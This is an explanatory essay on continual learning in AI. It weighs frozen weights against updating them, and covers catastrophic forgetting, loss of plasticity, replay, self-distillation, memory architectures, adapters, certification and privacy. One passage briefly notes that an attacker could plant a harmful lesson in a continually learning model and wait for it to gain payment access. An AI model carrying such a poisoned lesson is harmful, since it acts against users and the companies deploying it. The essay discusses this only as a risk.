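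Sean Goedecke takes roughly this position in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* Changing the weights of a released model is technically easy, because developers can feed new user input through their existing training system. Goedecke guesses that OpenAI keeps training its models in the background and occasionally releases a snapshot.

The claim is right about the rule, but a shuffled stream of examples is an unusual kind of experience. Suppose a network has one weight, which moves 10% of the way towards each example, and it trains on 100 examples with the value 0 and 100 with the value 10. The weight ends up somewhere around 5 if the examples are shuffled, but almost exactly at 10, with no trace of the zeros, if all the zeros come first. Work mostly arrives in blocks, with one client this month and another the next, and training a large network in that order can erase earlier skills.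 A critic like Sutton can also accept the whole argument, because his objection is to switching off the learning.

### Evolution and the fixed genome

The comparison with evolution is a more direct defence of frozen weights. A person's genome stays essentially fixed for life, while the brain it builds keeps learning. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to human learning. That would explain why training is slow, needs far more text than anyone could read and can destroy old skills, while a trained model can pick up a new skill from a few examples. Evolution and gradient descent are also linked mathematically, since under certain assumptions the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness.

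However, the result depends on which processes are paired. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay against the idea that language models merely predict text, pairs them differently.

| In people | Buckman's match | Astral Codex Ten's match |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training by gradient descent | Design by AI companies |
| What evolution produced | Trained weights, as the counterpart of DNA | Learning algorithms |
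| Learning during life | Learning in the context window | Training by gradient descent |

If training corresponds to evolution, as Buckman proposes, a newly released model is like a newborn, whose genome is supposed to stay fixed. If training instead corresponds to learning within a lifetime, the model is more like an adult whose brain has stopped changing. The analogy therefore doesn't show whether frozen weights are a defect.

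Evolution proves that fixed instructions can build a learner, but the learner it built has enormous room to learn. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, and the brain that grows from it has many trillions of adjustable connections. A frozen network with a trillion weights has the opposite proportions, since its weights take up about a terabyte and a million-token context window holds only a few megabytes of text. Buckman concedes part of this, noting that language models already have more parameters than human DNA could specify and are far more capable at the start of a session than a baby is at birth.

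Evolution also selected animals for their ability to learn. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, which likewise compares weights to DNA, suggests that ChatGPT had little direct "evolutionary pressure" to learn well. It would therefore be unsurprising if it didn't. Predicting text rewards some learning, since the start of a document helps to predict the end. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model has to use its own notes to succeed, should reward learning more.

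*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of optimisation within optimisation furthest. It describes a model and its training as a set of nested learning problems that update at different rates, and pretraining as in-context learning with the whole dataset as the context. In a standard language model, attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, adapts to every new token, while the layers that store long-term knowledge never adapt after training. The paper calls these update rates infinity and zero, and contrasts them with the brain, which works at many rates in between.

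"Nested Learning" compares current models to people who, like Henry Molaison, cannot form new lasting memories. It proposes a design with parts that update more slowly than the context window but are not frozen. Someone can therefore believe that all learning is optimisation and still consider frozen weights a fault.

### The laboratory as the learner

The boldest version of the claim treats a laboratory and its successive models as one learner. Each model may be frozen, but the laboratory trains another, partly on what users did with the last, so the larger system keeps updating. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship releases of seven laboratories and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases across the seven fell from 38 days in 2023 to 14 in 2025 and about 8 in early 2026. Even at the 2026 rate, a single laboratory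 releases a new flagship only about every eight weeks on average.

Releases are a poor measure of learning, because a company can ship the same improvement in one large release or three small ones. More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so the research group Epoch AI checks its estimates of AI progress for this effect.

Some companies run the loop much faster. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor described a system that trains its model, Composer, on real users' interactions and produces a new version every five hours. Cursor uses real users because they are much harder to simulate than the computer the model works on.

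People do much of the learning in this loop. Users reveal what went wrong, and staff decide what counts as an improvement, which data to use and which version to release. Goedecke describes training as manual work in which someone has to back out of failed directions and rescue stuck runs, and expects that a model that kept training without supervision would probably get worse. Microsoft has also spent decades improving Excel in response to how customers use it, but people don't generally say that Excel learns. The comparison weakens as models take over more of the work, and if they did all of it, the learning could no longer be credited to people. OpenAI's earlier models, for example, wrote some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra.

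The loop also learns different things than a worker does. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom considers a laboratory that retrains its model every month on successful coding sessions. This would improve the model's general picture of the world, but its record of its current situation would still exist only in its context. Patel expects future AI systems to "copy and merge all their learnings". Laboratories already merge learnings slowly, but much of what a model learns in one workplace never reaches them.

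### Whether brains use gradient descent

All of these arguments are more persuasive if brains learn by gradient descent too, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

The difficulty is working out how much each weight, or connection strength, contributed to the error. Neural networks normally do this with backpropagation, which works backwards from the output. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by two weights in turn, 2 and 3, giving 6 when the right answer is 10. The slope of the squared error with respect to the first weight is 2 × (6 − 10) × 3 = −24. The 3 is the second weight, so the correction to one weight depends on the value of another. A program can look up that value, but there is no obvious way for it to reach a synapse, the connection between two neurons.

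In an influential 2020 review, Lillicrap and colleagues argued that brains could get around this. The cortex has many connections that run back from later areas to earlier ones. Feedback through them could nudge the activity of earlier neurons, and the resulting differences in activity would indicate roughly how each synapse should change.

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, makes a much stronger claim for one version of this idea. The paper argues that neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, represent first a prediction and then the outcome within about 200 milliseconds, and that the difference between the two approximates the gradient. In a recent experiment the paper cites, researchers stimulated pairs of connected neurons at one rate for 100 milliseconds and then at another. Going from 25 to 50 pulses per second strengthened the connection,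 and going from 50 to 25 weakened it. A constant rate had no net effect, even at 50. This is evidence against Hebbian learning, the older theory that neurons strengthen their connection whenever they are active together.

O'Reilly's broader argument is less useful here. O'Reilly starts from the requirement that the brain use an algorithm "known to scale to human-level intelligence" and argues that only backpropagation qualifies. Citing the brain as proof that backpropagation can produce general intelligence is therefore circular. O'Reilly also describes a separate, faster kind of learning in output neurons of the hippocampus, much of which Molaison lost, so even in O'Reilly's account the brain uses more than one learning rule.

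Better evidence comes from mice. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, connected two groups of neurons, each with four or five cells, to a screen. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern towards a target angle, activity in the other turned it away, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached the target. The researchers therefore knew which way each neuron's activity should change. They recorded signals in the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input. As the error shrank, these signals became relatively stronger in the group that turned the pattern towards the target and weaker in the other, in all six mice. When the researchers activated cells that inhibit the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and learning broke down.

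A general reward signal would have affected both groups alike. Mark Harnett, who led the work, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from such a signal works but is inefficient. Backpropagation sends each neuron its own correction, and the mouse brain apparently does something similar. But the mouse signals followed the error's rate of change, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also don't yet know how much the signals change synapses rather than guide the neurons' activity at that moment.

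The main rival theory is that brains learn in a different order. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) proposes "prospective configuration", in which neural activity first settles into the pattern that would have given the right answer, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent.

Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but, because of an injured ear, hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led to the wrong expectation, including one that both expectations share, so the bear also expects a weaker salmon smell next time. With prospective configuration, the shared neuron's activity drops before any weight changes. The drop would also weaken the salmon prediction, so the network strengthens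 the connection from that neuron to the salmon prediction to compensate. The table shows a small version with one shared neuron, all weights starting at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

| | Expected sound (should be 0) | Expected smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.85 | 0.97 |

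Backpropagation corrects the sound faster here, but it does about three times as much damage to the smell for the same progress. In simulations by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration did better than backpropagation when a network had to update after every experience, learn several tasks or manage with few examples. People most clearly outperform current AI under these conditions. If the theory is right, part of the human advantage may come from the learning rule.

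A newer study, *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026), also counts against the claim. It compared recordings of people looking at thousands of pictures with the gradients that vision networks produce for the same pictures. The gradients predicted some brain activity that the networks' forward activity did not. But backpropagation runs from the last layer to the first, and the brain responses did not follow that order. The matches for all layers peaked at the same time, and their arrangement across the visual areas did not fit backpropagation either. Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and networks probably learn similar representations by different mechanisms. The result counts most against theories that involve a separate backward sweep. It is less clearly a problem for O'Reilly's theory, in which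 the error is only a difference in activity between two moments.

Even supporters of backpropagation in the brain disagree about how it would work. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* builds its model on neurons that signal errors explicitly, while O'Reilly sees no significant evidence for the separate pathways that such models need. Brains seem to send individual neurons specific corrections, but it is still unclear which algorithm produces them.

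### How much the term "gradient descent" can cover

The claim can survive nearly any result in neuroscience if its terms are loose enough. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, sorts learning rules by whether they follow the gradient exactly, approximate it or, like Hebbian learning, don't use it. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, show that such distinctions can vanish on paper. Let g be a small change that a rule makes to the weights. If the change reduces the loss, there is always a matrix M for which

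g = −M⁻¹∇L

This is natural gradient descent, which takes the steepest way down after redefining distances between settings of the weights. The matrix M specifies those distances and is symmetric and positive definite. With ordinary distances, M has no effect and the formula is plain gradient descent. The only geometrical requirement is that g point less than 90 degrees from the steepest way down. Performance may worsen temporarily if the rule improves it over the whole period.

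The prospective step in the bear example is about 23 degrees from the plain gradient descent step, so it counts as gradient descent in the broad sense, although Song and colleagues call their principle fundamentally different from backpropagation. In this sense, "all learning is gradient descent" means little more than that learning improves something in small steps. It would be more informative to state how close a rule comes to plain gradient descent. Shoji and colleagues offer a measure of this, which is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 at a right angle. The step in the bear example scores about 0.43.

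### What shared machinery would show

Suppose the claim is true in a strong sense, and every mammal's neocortex approximates backpropagation. A mouse and a mathematician would then learn by the same rule, but no amount of training would teach the mouse algebra. The same optimiser can therefore produce very different abilities, depending on the network's size and structure, its objective, its data and when it learns. Conversely, if brains turned out to use prospective configuration, that alone wouldn't show that networks trained by backpropagation can't become generally intelligent.

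Timing and data can matter even when the machinery is similar. The essayist Gwern conjectures that brains are extremely large networks that learn from little data in very large steps, and that this difference in training explains much of how they differ from language models. If so, Bouchard's complaint about slow learning would apply to settings that engineers can change.

If brains and networks used the same optimisation, it would be more plausible that methods carry over between them, and freezing would be a choice about engineering, cost and safety. Storing a separate terabyte of weights for each of a million customers would take a million terabytes, though developers could save space by storing only the changes. Goedecke points out that an attacker could plant a harmful lesson in a model that keeps learning, then wait until someone gives the model access to payments. Customers would also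 find it hard to upgrade, because a new model might not be able to use the weights containing what the old one had learned about their code over six months.

These obstacles might be worth overcoming if the extra training worked, but Goedecke doubts that it would. Programmers have tried deliberately training models on a single company's code, and by Goedecke's account this doesn't reliably teach a model how the code works. An automatic process that trained on whatever came in would be unlikely to do better.

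## What happens when a trained network keeps training

If freezing is only a choice, developers should be able to keep training a network after release. With ordinary gradient descent alone, however, the network tends to lose skills it already had and, after enough changes of task, to get worse at learning new ones. Researchers have found remedies for both problems, but mostly in models much smaller than the leading ones.

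### How new training overwrites old skills

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, happens because different tasks share weights. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its output is a times the first input plus b times the second. In task A the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 0. The network has already learned task A with a = 1 and b = 1, and now trains only on task B.

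The network's output on task B is a, so gradient descent lowers a from 1 to 0. It leaves b at 1, because b multiplies an input of 0 and has no effect on the error. The network now solves task B, but its answer on task A has dropped from 2 to 1. It could have solved both tasks with a = 0 and b = 2, but training on task B's data alone doesn't raise b.

The effect can be drastic in a language model. In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) trained a network with 8 billion weights on ordinary prose, then on Python code, then on mathematics. After the Python stage, the network continued a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence with lines of Python. It had started from random weights and trained on only about 500 million tokens of each kind of text, so a fully pretrained model would probably keep more of what it had learned.

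The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with new ones. In the example with two weights, replaying task A makes b rise as a falls, until the network solves both tasks. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a first task a language model retained after five later ones. Replaying samples of the earlier material raised the figure from 19.3% to 84.8%. Brains also seem to reduce the overlap. According to Transformer, the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex learns more gradually.

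### How a network loses the ability to learn

Replay protects old skills, but a network can also become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote, contains the best-known demonstration. The researchers paired classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained the network on 600 pictures of each class and tested it on another 100 of each. They then kept its weights for the next task, except those in the final layer, which they reset. The tasks didn't get harder, so a drop in accuracy on new tasks meant that the network was learning less well.

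*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a preprint (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), reports that the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%, so the network had lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. By then it did about as well as a linear network, which only adds up weighted pixels.

The linear network had a hidden advantage in this comparison. It has only a final layer, which was reset before each task, so it couldn't have deteriorated. The deep network had therefore fallen to the level of a linear network that starts each task from scratch. However, *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that linear learners keep their ability to learn over a sequence of tasks, so a linear network without the resets shouldn't have deteriorated either.

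Dohare and colleagues found that many of the deep network's artificial neurons, or units, had gone dormant or become nearly identical to others. A common type of unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. If training changes the unit's weights so that this total is negative for every picture, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to those weights then don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent can't revive the unit.

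Their repair, continual backpropagation, adds a few operations to each training step:

1. Update a running score, u, for every unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights, so units that contribute little get low scores.
2. Exempt units that are too new to have become useful.
3. From time to time, pick the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, give it fresh random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero.

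Because the new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, it has no effect on the output at first, but gradient descent can gradually put it to use. Replacements are rare, about one every 200 updates for a layer of 512 units in one experiment. With this change, the network kept its ability to learn on the ImageNet tasks, apparently indefinitely, and did better than with any other method tested.

"Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning" concludes that sustained learning requires "a random, non-gradient component". The paper's results are less clear-cut, because pulling all weights towards zero at each step, with no randomness, also let the network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. Shrinking the weights worked less well for a simulated ant learning to walk, because they became too small for it to commit to a good gait. Without any such intervention, the ant's walking improved for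 about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its environment had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed on every attempt. The ant learned by a reinforcement learning method that developers also use on language models.

These networks were tiny by current standards. In another experiment, loss of plasticity was worst in the smallest networks, but even the largest had some. Dohare and colleagues said that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. Reinforcement learning improves such models after trillions of tokens of pretraining, so they can clearly still learn. But pretraining data is shuffled, and a model trained on thousands of tasks one after another might learn less well.

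Liu and colleagues taught a language model with 8 billion weights six sets of material in sequence, with replay. By the end, the model retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set, but its recall of newly taught material had fallen from 76% at the start of the sequence to 38%. Their method allows each weight to move only within a narrow range, which may account for some of the decline.

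### Why training on a model's own answers does less damage

How much a model forgets also depends on who wrote the answers it trains on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught a language model with 3 billion weights to do mathematics, answer science questions and use software tools, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. Some copies imitated answers from a dataset (supervised fine-tuning), while others learned from pass-or-fail scores on their own attempts (reinforcement learning). When both groups were equally skilled at the new task, reinforcement learning had left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had eroded them, most sharply in mathematics.

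Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. At first the model gives one of them 40% of the time, the other 10%, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning strengthens the right answers the model already gives, which leads to roughly 80% and 20%. If the dataset contains only the second answer, supervised training pushes the model towards giving that one every time. The distance between old and new behaviour can be measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

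KL = Σ q ln(q/p)

where p is the old probability of an answer and q the new one. It is about 0.69 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after supervised training.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance on the new task predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere, and does so slightly better with p and q swapped. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, they also worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The benefit therefore comes from staying close to the old behaviour, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that. They don't know why a larger shift on one task damages others, or whether the pattern holds at frontier scale.

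When results are hard to score, self-distillation is an alternative that uses worked examples, with the model acting as its own teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model first answers a question unaided. The same model then sees the question together with an expert's example and assigns probabilities to each token of the unaided answer. Training moves the unaided probabilities towards those the model gives with the example in view. On a test of choosing software tools, a model with 7 billion weights got 42% right unaided and 100% with examples, which left a large gap for training to close.

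The researchers then taught the model three skills in a row: answering science questions, using tools and clinical reasoning. With self-distillation, it kept each skill while learning the next, but with supervised fine-tuning, it got worse at each skill once it started learning the next. They also tested it on news about natural disasters in 2025, published after its original training. The test included direct questions about facts in the articles and indirect questions that required using those facts.

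| How the model got the news | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Weights unchanged, with the right article in view | 91% | 100% |

The unchanged model did slightly better than any of the retrained ones, although it had the advantage of always being given the right article. These results give little reason to change a model's weights for written facts that a search can find.

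Self-distillation also depends on learning from context, the ability that defenders of frozen networks emphasise, because the teacher is a model that learns this way. A model with 3 billion weights learned too poorly from examples to teach itself, and did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning. Self-distillation was ahead by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. This counts against Javed's view that developers would have to build in continual learning from the start, though the evidence covers only three skills. The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning, and some forgetting remains. Results are mixed for models that reason at length before answering. Shenfeld and colleagues raised one such model's score on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, but *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*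 (2026) examines cases in which related methods fail.

### Memory that trains during use

Other researchers have redesigned the network so that part of it is meant to change after release. Titans, a design that Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, developed at Google, adds a small memory network to a language model. As text comes in, the memory network practises recalling it and takes a gradient step after each piece:

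S ← ηS − θ∇ℓ

M ← (1 − α)M + S

M stands for the memory's weights and ℓ for its error in recalling the new piece of text. The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the text is surprising, so surprising text changes the memory most. S carries some of that surprise forward, which helps the memory store what follows a surprising event, and α makes old material fade. The model computes new values of η, θ and α for each piece of text, while its main weights stay fixed. Although M consists of weights, it serves as state that the model carries from one piece of text to the next.

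The largest Titans model had 760 million weights. In one test it had to find a fact hidden in 16,000 tokens of distracting text. The best version succeeded 95.2% of the time, while three rival designs that also compress what they read scored zero. This shows good recall within one long text, but not that the model can build up skills over months. Other groups have found the work hard to check. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

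Hope, a design that Behrouz and colleagues built on their idea of nested learning, replaces the layers that normally stay fixed with a chain of blocks that update at different rates, some after a short stretch of text and others after a long one. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it. In one test, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard model lost much of the first when it learned the second, while a version with three levels of memory did nearly as well as a model that had learned only one language.

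The largest complete Hope model had 1.3 billion weights, though the researchers also fitted the new blocks into a Llama model with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such designs are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu noted that people still have to supply the model with organized data, whereas a person decides what to learn from a day of unsorted experience. Behrouz also doubted that the design would be enough.

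### Turning a document into weights

Another approach keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction, called a LoRA adapter. If W is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000. The adapter has 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Developers normally set these numbers by gradient descent, which takes time for every new document.

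In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to write the adapter in one go. This network has 309 million weights and was trained on a large collection of documents and questions. With the adapters it writes, the model answers questions without the document roughly as it would with the document in its input. For a model with 2 billion weights, it produced an adapter in under a second. On a standard reading test, the adapted model then scored 82.5% as high as the model did when given the text. Gradient descent took about 40 seconds per document, even when it trained on the exact question the model would be asked. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that their adapters may lead the model to treat every later question as if it were about the document.

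Devine, Ryan and colleagues at the company Interval have since applied the idea to a far larger model. In *Internalizer* (2026), they wrote adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. Given the correct preceding text from a document, the model predicted the next token correctly 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without it. So the adapter stores a good deal of the wording, but this doesn't show that the model can use the contents in its work.

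An adapter made from a document can't contain more about the task than the document does. If Patel's saxophone students can't put their skill into written notes, converting the notes into weights won't recover it. The conversion might still make written instructions easier to apply. Devine and colleagues cite a 2026 system, LatentSkill, that turned agents' instruction files into adapters for a model with 8 billion weights. The adapters worked better than putting the same files in the context window.

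### Continued pretraining without the old data

TFGN, Ganguli's own method, aims to let a model train on large new bodies of text without replaying the old ones. It adds a component to each layer that keeps updates for different subjects nearly at right angles to one another. In the example with two weights, task A depends only on a + b, so lowering a by 1 and raising b by 1 solves task B without changing task A's answer. That update is at right angles to the one that would change task A's answer. Large networks have many more such directions.

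Ganguli's best result came from a pretrained Llama model that grew to about 9 billion weights with the additions. It was trained on a billion tokens each of prose, Python and mathematics in turn. Its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) worsened by only 0.7% on earlier subjects, and its score on a common-sense test barely changed. In a closer comparison, where both networks started from random weights, perplexity on earlier subjects worsened by 9.5% with TFGN and 37.4% without it, though the network without TFGN was trained on half as many tokens per subject. Ganguli worked alone and has not published the mechanism, so other researchers can't readily check these results.

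The table compares the largest language model tested with each method to a network with a trillion weights, the estimated size of Google's Gemini 3 Pro according to Transformer.

| Method | Largest model tested | Share of a trillion weights | What the model had to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million | 0.08% | The contents of one long text |
| Hope | 1.3 billion, or 8 billion in an adapted Llama | 0.1% or 0.8% | Two languages in sequence, among other tests |
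| Doc-to-LoRA | 7 billion | 0.7% | One document at a time |
| TFGN | About 9 billion | 0.9% | Three subjects in sequence |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion | 1.4% | Three skills in sequence, on a 7-billion model |
| Internalizer | 284 billion | 28% | One short document at a time |

Only Internalizer comes near frontier size, and it doesn't test whether learning accumulates. The methods tested on sequences were given only a few tasks, whereas plasticity in the ImageNet experiment declined over hundreds or thousands. So no one knows whether any of these methods would let a leading model learn on the job for a year.

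### Products that learn from use, and reasons to freeze the rest

Some widely used products learn from use. Transformer cites social media algorithms, which adapt to each user's interests in real time, though it says they only "kind of" learn continually. Among language models, the clearest cases are Cursor's Tab and Composer, which learn from all their users together, not separately for each person or company. Google's Vertex AI lets customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini, but they have to assemble the data and start the training themselves. Ganguli describes every frontier language model in use in 2026 as frozen at its last checkpoint. Leading chatbots store what they remember about a user as text outside the weights, and none is known to update its weights separately for each user as they talk.

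Cost is one reason to keep a model's weights frozen during use. To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once if they share those weights. Suppose a model takes up a terabyte and all of it is read for each token. To produce one token for each of 100 users, the chips read one terabyte if the users share the weights, but 100 terabytes if everyone has a personal copy. Training during use also adds a gradient step to the forward pass. Adapters avoid most of the extra reading and storage. Transformer compares the memory one takes up to that of a short phone video, but reports that adapters suit small updates better than large changes of skill.

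Liu and colleagues argue that "loss of certification" is the biggest drawback of updating a released model, ahead of computing time. By the time a model is in wide use, it has benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and perhaps an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact file. Changing the weights produces a different file, so the checks have to start again.

Liu and colleagues propose a solution based on rounding. Companies often release models with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. If neighbouring levels are 0.1 and 0.2, a weight stored as 0.1 can rise to just under 0.15 and still round back to 0.1. Their method stores new knowledge only in changes small enough to disappear in rounding, so rounding the updated model reproduces the released file exactly. Models updated this way learned 83–99% of a set of real facts. But the updated model behaves differently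 from the released one, and the researchers say the original validation doesn't carry over to it. The method makes an update easy to limit and undo, but someone still has to test whether the update is safe.

Continued training also raises privacy problems. Replay, the most dependable protection against forgetting, requires keeping old data. Ganguli notes that privacy rules may forbid this, which is one reason to develop methods without replay. A model can also leak what it has learned. Behrouz and colleagues mention in the Titans paper that networks which memorise their training data raise privacy concerns. The risk is greater if one customer's documents alter weights that other customers use. A company can delete a note or a customer's separate adapter, but removing one person's information from shared weights is much harder, because training spreads it across numbers that also encode everything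 else the model has learned.

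## How a network with fixed weights can still learn

Changing a network's weights can cause forgetting and loss of plasticity, and it requires repeated safety checks. Defenders of frozen networks suggest avoiding these problems by keeping the weights fixed and letting the network learn by updating the state it carries from one step to the next. The simple rule that moves an estimate 10% of the way to each new measurement works like this, since only the estimate changes. Researchers have known since 1990 that a network's weights can hold far more complicated rules, including the ones that train other networks. They disagree about how good the rules found by training will be, and how much a network can learn with them.

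### Learning rules stored in weights

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate a learning algorithm that changes weights. A recurrent network feeds some of its own output back in as input. Their theorem covers most of the networks and learning algorithms in use at the time. They demonstrated it by converting a network that learns by backpropagation into one with fixed weights.

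Such a conversion has to use signals in place of the weights that would have changed. In the earlier example of gradient descent, one step raised a network's single weight from 3 to 3.8. A larger recurrent network can make the same update to a 3 stored as a signal circulating in a loop. When the input of 2 and the right answer of 10 arrive, its fixed connections multiply 3 by 2, subtract the result from 10 to get 4, and add 0.05 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 0.8 to the signal. This raises the signal to 3.8 without changing any connection.

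*Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) presents a method for designing networks that learn while their weights stay fixed. The weights encode a learning algorithm, and the network's recurrent loops store what it has learned, much as short-term memory does.

In these early networks, people chose the learning rule, but *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) used gradient descent to find one. At each step, the network received the inputs to an unknown function and had to predict its value, and it received the correct value one step later. After a run of examples, the function changed. No single guess at the function predicts well across such a sequence, so training pushed the weights towards a procedure for working out each new function quickly.

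The network that learned quadratic functions of two variables had 5,373 weights. After training, it could approximate a new function from about 35 examples. The learning procedure it had acquired was good but not ideal, since six well-chosen examples would determine such a function exactly. Training the network took far more examples, with up to 25,000 passes through 128 functions and up to 1,000 examples of each, for a total of up to about 3 billion.

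On a simpler set of logic functions, training never produced a working procedure in two older recurrent designs, but it did in LSTM, a design that better preserves information over many steps. When the training sequences included more examples of each function, the network learned more slowly but more precisely.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Two research groups extended the idea to reinforcement learning in November 2016. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on a game with two slot machines. Each machine paid out with its own random probability, and the network had 100 pulls to win as much as it could. It played 20,000 games during training, each with new probabilities. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new games.

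The frozen network did better than two standard methods for this problem, UCB and Thompson sampling, but not as well as Gittins indices, the best possible strategy. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations. A network trained without seeing whether its last pull had paid out did no better than chance, so the original network was using earlier payouts to choose what to do next.

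*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method, which the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as learning at two speeds. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights slowly, after several rounds of a task, while the network's internal signals adapt within the task. These signals carry over from one round to the next but reset when a new task begins.

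The table compares the trained network's total reward with that of the best human-designed method, on slot machines and on random worlds with ten states and five actions.

| Task | Random choices | Best method designed by people | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 slot machines, 10 pulls | 5.1 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 slot machines, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 slot machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
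| Random worlds, 10 rounds | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random worlds, 100 rounds | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

The learned procedure was slightly ahead on short tasks and fell behind on long ones. Fixed weights were not the cause, although critics would expect them to produce this pattern. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate recorded play by the Gittins method, it did as well as that method even with 50 machines and 500 pulls. Fixed weights could therefore implement the better procedure, but reinforcement learning had not produced those weights.

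### How attention can take a gradient step

Language models are transformers, a type of network built around attention. In an attention layer, fixed weights turn each token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query by the keys of other tokens to get a score for each, then adds up their values in proportion to the scores. Before adding the values, standard models use softmax to convert the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention skips this step.

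von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a layer of linear attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent exactly. Suppose the context contains pairs of numbers, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and the task is to find a weight w so that wx predicts y. Half the summed squared error is

L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and its slope is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0, the slope is −Σ yᵢxᵢ, so a gradient step of size η moves the weight to η Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

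wx = η Σ yᵢxᵢx

An attention layer can produce the same prediction. With x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value, the scores are xᵢx. If the layer multiplies each value by its score, adds up the results and multiplies the total by η, it produces η Σ yᵢxᵢx.

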